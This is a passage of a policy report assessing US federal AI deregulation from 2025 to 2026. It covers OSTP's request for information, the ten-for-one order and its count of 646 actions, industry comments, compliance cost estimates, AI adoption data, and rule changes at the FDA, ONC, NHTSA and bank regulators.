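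Repeal is the obvious remedy only for direct hindrances, and OSTP gave little evidence of those. It asserted that "a number of regulations" directly target AI and are a major hindrance, but its only example was guidance that stops federal workers from using AI on their work computers for reasonable purposes. That guidance restricts the government's own staff, and OSTP didn't identify the document.

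OSTP asked others to be more precise by describing the AI application that each rule was blocking and citing the rule's place in the Code of Federal Regulations or the US Code, the official collections of regulations and statutes. A citation, unlike a general complaint that health regulation is slow, helps an agency work out which sentence to amend and whether it has the power to amend it. OSTP also asked which waivers and exemptions agencies had but rarely used.

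In its request, OSTP wrote that realizing the benefits of AI "cannot be done through complete de-regulation" and that good policy frameworks build the public trust that adoption depends on. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US Crowdsourcing De-Regulation* (2025), interpreted the request as an effort to modernize and streamline rules more than to eliminate them.

Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, wrote for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, that OSTP had asked "precisely the wrong question." They wanted it to withdraw the request, gather evidence on the risks of unregulated AI and ask how the law should address them. They also argued that OSTP's job is to give the president scientific advice, not to collect support for a conclusion it had already reached. They described the request as asking how to eliminate safeguards,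 which isn't quite fair, since OSTP asked for changes that would preserve the purposes of the rules. But they are right that it asked only about rules that hinder AI, and not about where rules were missing.

### Has OSTP published any results?

OSTP has apparently not published a summary of the answers to the request or a list of rules to repeal. As of October 2026, the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, had executive orders, fact sheets and officials' remarks, but no findings from the request. In August 2026 the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, described the request only as the start of the promised review.

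The answers are mostly public, and companies cited particular rules, but the government's response is missing. When OSTP asked for submissions, it said that it would not reply to them individually and that the request did not commit it to any action.

The administration has a reasonable case for reviewing rules before repealing them. OSTP argues that many rules that hinder AI also serve an important purpose, such as keeping faulty medical devices away from patients. Repealing such a rule outright would remove that protection too, and the companies affected by the rule know best which part causes the trouble. Executive Order 14179 also puts review before suspension, revision or rescission.

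A specific complaint with a citation also helps an agency build its case for repeal during notice and comment, which matters because a hurried repeal is easier to overturn in court.

The case has weakened with time, though. Comments closed in October 2025. The stages of an ordinary repeal add up to about 300 days, so an agency with a proposal ready then could have finished in late August 2026. Few agencies would have had one ready, and drafting takes months. But OSTP could have published a list of the rules under review without notice and comment, and a year after the comment deadline it had apparently not done so. Executive Order 14179 also told agencies to grant exemptions while they worked on repeals, so Trump did not think relief had to wait for the full procedure.

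### The rules and what happened to them

| Instrument | Rule named | Whom it bound | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179 | Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies and, through Commerce's survey, the largest developers | Trump had already revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| Executive Order 14179 | M-24-10, on using AI | Federal agencies | OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 |
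| Executive Order 14179 | M-24-18, on buying AI | Federal agencies | OMB replaced it with M-25-22 in April 2025 |
| Executive Order 14192 | None on AI | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AI Action Plan | FTC investigations and orders, as a group | The companies concerned | The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025 |
| AI Action Plan | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | The plan asked for edits to a voluntary document |
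| OSTP request | Guidance against federal workers' use of AI, with no document cited | Federal workers | OSTP announced no rescission in the request |

### How much of the Action Plan has the administration carried out?

The broadest check on the plan is the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It tracked all 103 recommendations, including those on data centers, exports and security, and gave credit only for progress that the public could verify. As of August 27, 2026, the results were:

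| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

For each of the seven completed items, an agency had finished a public "administrative output," such as a report or a program, which may have changed little for anyone outside the government. The 33 unverifiable items are not necessarily failures, since some of the plan concerns intelligence and defense, where agencies may have acted without announcing it.

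Overall, the Wilson Center judged the results favorably, because 61 of the 103 recommendations were complete or partly implemented even by this strict measure. But it found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Most of its evidence was guidance, requests for information, funding announcements, task forces and the like. It found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, improved their purchasing or brought new infrastructure online.

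On the promise to review regulation, the audit lists OSTP's request, the December 2025 order against state AI laws and the Justice Department task force that followed from that order. It reports no federal regulation that an agency repealed as a result of the review. This doesn't prove that there were none, because an agency could have changed a rule to help AI without crediting the plan. Such changes would have to come from the regulators of particular industries.

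### The ten-for-one order and the count of 646

OMB's part of the AI Action Plan's red tape chapter relies on Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on January 31, 2025. The order requires agencies across the government to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the total cost of new regulations also had to be well below zero. Under the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), an agency generally can't issue a regulation that is missing from the government's published agenda unless OMB's director approves it in writing, and from fiscal 2026 the director sets a cost limit for each agency.

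In December 2025 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, published the first year's results. Agencies had completed 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. The White House (2025) announced savings of $211.8 billion, or more than $600 per American.

The ratio depends heavily on what OIRA counted. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* defines a deregulatory action as any final action that saves money, however minor, including the withdrawal of a memo. A regulatory action counts only if it imposes costs and is "significant," a term for rules with large economic or policy effects. An agency could therefore withdraw an old policy letter and issue a small new regulation, and OIRA would record one deregulatory action and no regulatory action. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of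 Federal Regulations.

The dollar figure is a present value, meaning OIRA discounted all future savings and added them into a single sum. OIRA converts this to an annual figure by multiplying by 0.07, which gives about $14.8 billion a year, or roughly $44 per American.

*Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, argues that even these savings are doubtful. The Treasury accounts for 61% of them, but none of its 118 actions was a rulemaking. Many declared old tax rulings obsolete, including some on a provision that Congress had repealed in 2013. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion, and its list includes the repeal of chemical security standards whose legal authority had lapsed in July 2023. It is hard to see what companies were still spending to comply with the repealed tax provision or the lapsed standards. OIRA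 hasn't published the calculations behind individual actions, so outsiders can't check them.

For AI, the more useful document is OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists every action by title. Two of the 646 titles concern AI, or about 0.3%:

- The Labor Department rescinded a 2024 bulletin on how federal wage and labor standards apply when employers use AI and automated systems. The bulletin was guidance about existing law, and the law is still there. An employer whose software undercounts hours still owes the wages.
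- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and investment advisers use predictive data analytics. It had never taken effect, so no firm had to comply with it.

Neither the Labor Department's AI bulletin nor the SEC's AI proposal was a binding rule. The Labor Department reported no savings from any of its 26 actions, including the bulletin. The SEC reported $4.2 billion in savings from 23 actions but gave no figure for the AI proposal.

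A rule's effect on AI may not be clear from its title. The list includes new environmental review procedures at Commerce, the Energy Department and other agencies, which may help companies that build data centers. A general change to health or transport rules could also help AI products without mentioning them. But if the administration had repealed a major AI regulation in those eight months, it would have had every reason to list it.

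Commerce's nine actions don't include the AI Diffusion Rule, although the department announced the rule's "rescission" in May 2025, well within the fiscal year. Export rules can evidently qualify, because the nine include a change to firearms license requirements by the bureau that also regulates chip exports. The omission fits GAO's finding that Commerce had only announced a plan to rescind the rule.

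Later figures show the same pattern for AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank sympathetic to the ten-for-one policy, examined the administration's July 2026 regulatory agenda in *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026). It found 64 recently completed rules with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, and none of their titles mentions AI. The administration classed 25 of these rules as deregulatory and 12 as regulatory, a ratio of about two to one, and the rest were mostly payments and programs. The institute says smaller actions and withdrawn guidance may still bring the total to ten to one.

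The agenda listed 345 rules of that size in all, up from 243 a year earlier. The institute attributes the increase to deregulation, because agencies must write a new rule to repeal an old one. That supports the administration's argument that real repeal is slow.

The administration has a stronger record on slowing new regulation. The GW center criticizes the headline numbers but calls the slowdown substantive. Agencies published 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024, and the Federal Register shrank from 107,262 pages to 61,584. Comparing 2025 with 2024 overstates the slowdown, since outgoing administrations rush to finish their rules, but 2025 also had fewer pages than the first year of Biden's term or of Trump's first term.

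For AI developers, this may matter more than all 646 deregulatory actions. In 2024, Chilson mainly feared the guidance and regulations that agencies were still preparing under Biden's order. Trump ended the order that required that work and then made it harder for any agency to start more. Developers gained by avoiding future rules, but the gain can't be measured because nobody knows which rules agencies would have finished.

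## What do companies say is in their way, and how large is the burden?

Trade groups and think tanks that answered OSTP's request in October 2025 cited dozens of federal rules, but nearly all of them affect businesses that use AI. None of six prominent replies cited a federal rule that specifically restricts training. The complaint all six shared was about state laws, although OSTP had asked about federal ones. Estimates of the burden of AI rules range from weeks of paperwork to hundreds of thousands of lost jobs, and the largest come from modeling assumptions, not from companies' accounts.

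### What six groups told OSTP

CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, said in its *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* that it had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" that harm AI development. It hadn't found a harmful federal privacy law either. Its federal concerns were a proposed Commerce import control on data center parts and three bills that could make chips scarcer or limit who can rent computing power. CCIA conceded that none of these burdened anyone yet. In November 2026, Commerce imposed its own controls on remote access to chips, so one of these concerns has since come true in another form.

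Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market campaign group, also did not name any existing federal rule as a barrier. It asked for a temporary moratorium on new AI rules.

The other four gave longer lists of barriers. TechNet (2025) represents executives at more than 100 technology companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) represents businesses of every size. Business Roundtable's *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* comes from an association of more than 200 chief executives. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) wrote *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* for a research group that discloses funding from companies on both sides of the issues it covers.

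The table sorts the rules by whether each mainly concerns training, deployment or compute. CFR stands for the Code of Federal Regulations and USC for the US Code.

| Reply | Training | Deployment | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | None in force; wants to keep fair use (17 USC 107) | None | Proposals only |
| Americans for Prosperity | None | None | The AI Diffusion Rule, described as withdrawn |
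| TechNet | Health privacy rules (45 CFR 160); an export rule on frontier models (15 CFR 744) | Medical software (21 CFR 820); health records (HTI-1); vehicle standards; truck drivers' hours (49 CFR 395); credit (12 CFR 1002); stock trading (SEC Rule 15c3-5); federal purchasing (FedRAMP, FAR Part 39, Section 508) | Grid connection approvals |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Financial privacy (15 USC 6801–6809); health privacy; child abuse material laws (18 USC 2258A, 2258E) | FDA electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) and drug labeling; the Equal Credit Opportunity Act; bank model guidance (SR 11-7); suspicious activity reports (31 USC 5318(g)); vehicle standards; military cloud approvals; FedRAMP | Clean Water Act section 404; environmental and historic reviews; export controls in general |
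| Business Roundtable | Health privacy; limits on releasing government data | FDA guidance on device updates; SR 11-7; the FTC's Rytr order | Environmental reviews |
| Fruits and colleagues | None | Pilot certificates (49 USC 44703); vehicle standards (49 CFR 571.114); device approval (21 CFR 814); credit denials (12 CFR 1002.9); Medicare telehealth (42 CFR 410.78); OMB memo M-24-10 | None |

The table covers only six of the replies OSTP received. All six came from organizations that lobby or write about policy professionally, so a hospital or startup that wrote on its own may have cited different rules.

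Medical software, credit and vehicles came up most often. All four of the longer replies objected to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles software that changes after approval. Three objected to the requirement that lenders give rejected loan applicants specific reasons, and three objected to vehicle standards that assume a driver.

Few of the items concern training, and most of those are limits on data or testing. The exception is the export rule that TechNet cited, which covers sending frontier models abroad, not training them. Privacy law restricts what developers can do with patients' and bank customers' records. The Chamber also asked for a narrow exemption from the laws on child sexual abuse material, so that developers could legally test whether their models produce it.

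Some items have little to do with AI. The Chamber objected to rules that make drug companies hand out medication guides on paper and send paper notices about generic drugs. Those rules cost a company the same whether or not it uses AI.

Other items were already out of date. Fruits and colleagues blamed gaps in M-24-10 for federal agencies' chatbot bans and wanted OMB to clarify the memo, which OMB had replaced six months earlier. TechNet objected to a Commerce rule on exporting frontier models, probably the AI Diffusion Rule. On the same day, Americans for Prosperity told OSTP that Commerce had withdrawn that rule in May, although the rule was still legally in effect. Business Roundtable asked the FTC to set aside the Rytr order, which was still in force, and the commission did so that December.

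### Is the problem a rule or the lack of one?

TechNet argues that in many sectors the main barrier is "not a specific rule but a pervasive lack of clarity" about how existing rules apply. For example, the FTC has brought cases over biased algorithms and misused data without saying what evidence would prove a violation. The maker of a diagnostic tool can't easily tell when retraining it will require a new FDA submission. TechNet says companies respond by delaying products or doing more than the law requires. Business Roundtable agrees that a lack of regulation and guidance can impede innovation, just as overregulation can.

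If they are right, agencies need to write more guidance. Withdrawing guidance, as the Labor Department did with its bulletin on AI and wage law, leaves the law in place and gives employers less explanation of it.

The business groups disagree about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The Chamber wants it revised because state legislators treat it as a baseline for their own laws. TechNet wants regulators to presume that a company following the framework has met key legal duties, and Business Roundtable calls it a strong example of guidance.

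TechNet's claim is hard to test because every broad law leaves some cases in doubt. TechNet also wants "safe harbors" that reduce the risk of enforcement for companies in approved programs, so part of what it calls clarity is protection from penalties. And some of the rules it cites are already clear. A truck that stops on a highway shoulder must have warning devices, such as triangles, around it within ten minutes, and a truck with nobody inside has no one to place them.

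### The case that the rules are protections

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, asked OSTP to withdraw the inquiry, calling existing laws "a necessary protection for those affected by" AI. EPIC also argued that laws written before modern AI protect people too little, since automated systems already make opaque or biased decisions about housing, jobs and benefits.

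EPIC also argued that companies that entered the market responsibly have already paid for legal review and safer design. If the government then removes the rules, EPIC said, it wastes that spending and rewards competitors that cut corners.

EPIC didn't discuss particular rules, and its case is much stronger for some than for others. The duty to explain a loan denial protects the applicant, who may need the reason to correct an error or prove discrimination. Fruits and colleagues would accept explanations that meet set testing standards even if nobody can fully interpret the model, which would shift some risk to the applicant. Limits on truckers' driving hours exist because tired drivers crash, so they protect nobody when software drives. The argument about wasted spending doesn't apply to those limits either, because no driverless truck company gained an advantage by complying with them.

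### Do other comments show the same pattern?

A much larger set of comments supports some of this. In February 2025 OSTP asked what the AI Action Plan should contain, and later published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all of them and read 45 closely.

The researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model labeled comments by type of author and gave each comment up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate." The models agreed on about 99% of author labels and about 85% of outlook labels. The researchers used Gemini for the full set because it was cheaper, and discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague. That left 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from a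 group they called civil society, which included everyone else, even trade associations and JPMorgan.

Technology companies mostly agreed on American leadership and overriding state AI laws, but disagreed about how much regulation they wanted. OpenAI and Meta warned that rules would slow them down. Microsoft and IBM favored voluntary frameworks, while Anthropic wanted mandatory tests for developers if there was evidence that AI posed critical national security risks. Venture capital firms wanted the least regulation. Most advocacy groups in the close reading wanted enforceable duties, such as bias audits and ways for people to contest a decision.

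The study supports the finding that state law is the industry's common complaint. It also suggests that a trade association's letter can hide disagreement among its members.

This analysis isn't an independent check, because the 45 responses the researchers read closely included those from Business Roundtable, the Chamber and the International Center for Law & Economics. OSTP's question was also broader, and the labels describe attitudes rather than specific rules. Agreement between two models doesn't show that the labels are correct. The instructions told the model to label a comment as hawkish on national security if it stressed American leadership in international competition. Since the request was about American leadership, that probably inflated the share of comments labeled hawkish.

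All six replies to the later request cited 1,000 or more state bills introduced in 2025, but only CCIA gave the number that had passed, nearly 200. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, counted 219 new laws from 1,065 bills. Many of these laws create task forces, provide funding or cover a single sector. A privacy association's tracker listed 56 bills that apply broadly to private companies, of which six had passed. The bill totals therefore overstate the burden, but even six laws can burden a company that sells nationally, especially if they conflict.

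### What does compliance cost?

Official estimates exist for only a few AI rules, and they are rough. The lowest is Commerce's total of 5,000 hours a year for its proposed quarterly reports on large training runs. The Chamber, TechNet and CCIA all told Commerce that this was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. Even the top of that range is about 0.6% of the $139 million cost of the training run in the earlier example.

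California produced more detailed figures for draft rules under its privacy act, which would require businesses to assess privacy risks and let people opt out of some automated decisions. Economists commissioned by the state assumed:

- 120 hours of work for each business's first risk assessment, at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768.
- 240 to 360 hours of programming to meet the rules on automated decisions, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810.
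- Later years at 15% to 30% of the first year's cost.

Estimated total costs in the first year are $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. Each figure is the average of three scenarios, in which 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses under the act would be covered, because the actual share was unknown.

Rinehart thinks these totals are too low and makes two fair criticisms. He says that the average assumes many businesses will escape the rules, and that a small company may hire consultants at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of a first risk assessment to $17,760.

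His long-run totals are wrong, though. He uses the state's own numbers to estimate that the risk assessments will cost $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years. But $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine adds up to at most $765 million, even before discounting. By the same method, the automated decision rules would cost at most $3.1 billion, not the $18 billion to $28 billion he gives. All of these totals appear to be ten times too high.

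Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take. For Commerce's reports, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, compared with an official average of 333. He concluded that officials systematically underestimate the hours, but ChatGPT's first-year estimate was below the official figure, as was its range for California's automated decision rules. The chatbots' figures are guesses, not based on observing companies fill in the forms.

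A 2018 GAO review that Rinehart cites is better evidence that official figures are unreliable. GAO reviewed 200 paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

California's cost estimates also covered a broader rule than the one it adopted. An early draft required risk assessments for all AI training, according to CCIA, but the final version requires them only for systems that make significant decisions about consumers. The Chamber estimates the cost of the final rules at over half a billion dollars.

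The largest estimates start from Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. For the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the institute's method to the whole country with a standard macroeconomic model. They estimated that the country could lose 92,000 jobs if such rules slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17%, or 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output if the rules instead reduced productivity by 1%.

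The law had not taken effect when these estimates were made. The decline in investment or productivity was an assumption, and the model only calculated its consequences. Changing that assumption alone multiplied the estimated job losses by almost eight.

The state and national results are also hard to reconcile. Colorado is about 2% of the US economy, so a proportional loss nationwide would be roughly 50 times the state's $7 billion. The Chamber's national figure is less than eight times as large. Part of the gap could be business that moves from Colorado to other states, which is a loss to Colorado but not to the country. In that case, multiplying one state's losses would be a poor way to estimate national costs.

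Copyright could cost developers far more than any of this paperwork. CCIA calculated that a license fee of a tenth of a cent per work would cost a developer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 per book.

### Why do most businesses not use AI?

If regulation were the main obstacle to using AI, businesses that don't use it should say so. The best data come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is sent to a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to within six months.

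In the survey's AI supplement, North Carolina businesses with no plans to adopt AI most often said that it was "not applicable" to them, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The second most common reason was not knowing what AI can do. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, from the same department, notes that lack of relevance was a bigger obstacle than cost.

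These results cover one state, and they can't rule out regulation as an obstacle. A clinic may consider AI irrelevant because nobody sells a tool that the rules allow. The survey also counts businesses equally, so a few hospitals or banks with serious legal problems would barely affect the percentages. But the answers suggest that federal deregulation would not persuade most non-users to start using AI.

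The US Chamber of Commerce told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that nearly 60% of small businesses use generative AI, up almost 20% in a year. This is about three times the Census Bureau's figure, perhaps because the Chamber's survey counts occasional use of a chatbot. If the Chamber is right, adoption has been fast despite the rules it objects to, and if the Census Bureau is right, lack of interest explains much of the gap in adoption.

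### Can investment or computing trends show the effect of policy?

A rise in AI investment or training compute since January 2025 would not by itself show that deregulation caused it, because both were already growing quickly. In May 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that frontier models' training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year, a finding that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites. If that trend had continued for two more years, training runs would now be 16 to 25 times as large with no change in policy. Crediting Trump's orders would require showing growth above that trend and ruling out other explanations, such as better chips, higher revenue and competition from Chinese developers.

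Carvão and colleagues report that by mid-March 2025, Microsoft was telling the White House it would invest more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure that year. Trump had revoked Biden's order less than two months earlier. Companies plan spending on that scale well in advance. Much of what they built in 2025 therefore reflects decisions they made under Biden.

Economists usually handle this problem by comparing a group that a policy affected with a similar group that it didn't. That is difficult here because the executive orders applied to the whole country at once. An analyst could compare developers just above and just below Biden's reporting threshold, but at most 15 companies were above it. The burden Trump removed was also well under 1% of the cost of a large training run, so its effect would be too small to detect in such data.

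The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use on November 17, 2025, according to Poleg, a writer who tracks the series. It had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function. The share of businesses reporting AI use jumped partly because of this change, so comparing 2024 with 2026 exaggerates the increase.

### Does the burden fall hardest on small firms?

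In theory, compliance should cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. Working out whether a law applies costs about the same for a product with 100 customers as for one with a million, so a large company can spread the cost over far more sales. Official estimates of the first-year cost of California's risk assessment and automated decision rules add up to $34,000. That would be about 1.1% of revenue for a company that earns $3 million, and about 0.001% for one that earns $3 billion. The small company may also have to hire the consultants that a large one already employs.

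Legal uncertainty adds to the burden, especially for startups. A large company can pay for a legal opinion, or take the risk and defend itself in court. A startup may not survive one lawsuit, so it has more reason to avoid markets where the law is unclear. Broad definitions add to the uncertainty. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the state's water board warned that a 2025 California bill about automated decisions could cover Excel workbooks.

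AI use is higher among large companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local laws, and that a third would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's or California's.

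But small companies also have fixed costs other than legal ones, such as cleaning up their data and finding someone who understands AI, and these would produce the same gap between large and small companies. Relevance and knowledge came first in the North Carolina answers. The Chamber's "would scale back" answers are predictions, which businesses can get wrong. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected AI use to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it rose 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Their later predictions were closer.

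Small firms are also exempt from some of the rules that worry the Chamber. Crenshaw and Richards describe a coffee shop owner who hesitates to expand into other states, and they estimate that California's privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. But California's privacy act covers few coffee shops, because it applies mainly to businesses with large revenues or personal data on a great many people. The state therefore counted only 52,326 covered businesses.

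Fruits and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation to show the cost of conflicting state laws. It put the cost of differing state privacy laws at more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small businesses. The study covered privacy laws, not AI laws, so it doesn't settle how much conflicting AI laws cost. Small businesses' share, about a fifth, also isn't obviously disproportionate, since they produce well over a fifth of the country's output.

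The argument that regulation holds companies back is most convincing for small companies that sell AI to regulated industries. A startup with one diagnostic product has to deal with the FDA and health privacy law before it earns anything, and it has no simpler product to sell while it waits. A published answer on when an update needs a new approval could help these companies more than repealing a rule.

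Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, opposes exemptions based on size. It argues that a company that outgrew its exemption would suddenly face every rule at once, and that a rule small firms can't bear is probably too heavy for everyone. The first point is reasonable, but the group's members would also benefit if smaller competitors had the same fixed costs.

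## Have agencies eased the rules on using AI in regulated industries?

Federal agencies have eased some rules on using AI, but mostly by rewriting guidance or enforcing less, which leaves the underlying law in place. In health care, the largest change to a binding rule about AI does not take effect until December 28, 2026. A hospital that buys an AI tool to read scans has one new federal duty, and its other duties are nearly the same as in January 2025.

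### Health care

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley, the software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasons for them so as not to rely mainly on the software. A program that reads a patient's drug list and warns of a dangerous combination, citing its source, can qualify, but one that marks a suspected tumor on a scan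 can't.

In 2022, FDA issued guidance on how it interpreted those tests. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

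Lawyers disagree about how much FDA's updated guidance matters. McDermott Will & Schulte tells clients in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that companies can now sell more products without FDA review, while Cooley calls the updates incremental. Both can be right, because the change helps only companies whose products are near the line between needing FDA review and not needing it. Greenberg Traurig notes in *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* that FDA's guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. FDA also can't change the statutory tests.

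Commissioner Marty Makary said that this guidance and a companion document on wellness products would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also found it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment. The next day FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a significant shift in approach.

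The change to a binding rule came from another part of the health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health records software. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the certification program as voluntary. But hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programs, so a records company that wants hospital customers has little choice but to get certified.

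Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, together known as a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

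In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model cards and remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven (Vaidya 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC "significantly scaled back" its plan (Landi 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it kept the part that ends the model cards and the risk management duty.

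The main effective date is December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the model card requirement was still law in early December. ONC had already relaxed some other certification requirements without changing the rule. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* reports that ONC declined to pursue developers whose only lapse was missing a January 2026 deadline.

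ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It expects the whole rule, which includes many changes unrelated to AI, to save $1.55 billion.

Most of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and audit software, not doctors on shift, which is a good answer to ONC's first argument. ONC's third argument also has a gap, because many tools built into records software fall outside FDA's review, leaving only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them. Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, but small ones may lack the bargaining power.

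### Vehicles

Federal law doesn't require a company to get approval before it puts a driverless car on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as mirrors, brakes and lights. A driverless car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all the standards. They become an obstacle when a company wants to build a vehicle without some of the required equipment, as Nuro did.

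The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes federal vehicle safety standards, has used exemptions more freely since 2025. That spring it opened an exemption program for demonstration vehicles, previously limited to imports, to American-made models. In August it used the program to exempt a robotaxi with no steering wheel made by Zoox, which Amazon owns. Exemptions for commercial sale are harder to get, and the statute caps them at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, a limit only Congress can raise.

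In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend its standards on gear shifting, windshield wiping and defogging, and lighting so that they suit vehicles with no driver. Manufacturers have to comply with the existing standards until NHTSA issues a final rule.

NHTSA did change one binding requirement quickly. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also excused them from reporting some driver-assistance crashes when the only reason to report was that a vehicle needed a tow. Companies now file fewer reports, so the public learns about fewer crashes.

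In October 2025, the Transportation Department gave Aurora, a driverless truck company, a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead of the warning triangles that a driver would set out.

### Banks and brokers

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses. From 2011, federal supervisors expected banks to keep an inventory of these models, have independent staff test them, and monitor how well they worked. These expectations were guidance, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers relied on them heavily.

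The three main bank regulators replaced their model risk management guidance on April 17, 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its handbook on model risk and its 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC had applied the old version to banks with as little as $1 billion.

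More important for banks, the FDIC said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). The old guidance had force because examiners could criticize a bank that ignored it. The bank then risked a poor rating, which can delay a merger or a new branch. A bank can now cut back its testing of a loan model without that risk, although regulators can still act against unsafe banking practices under the statutes.

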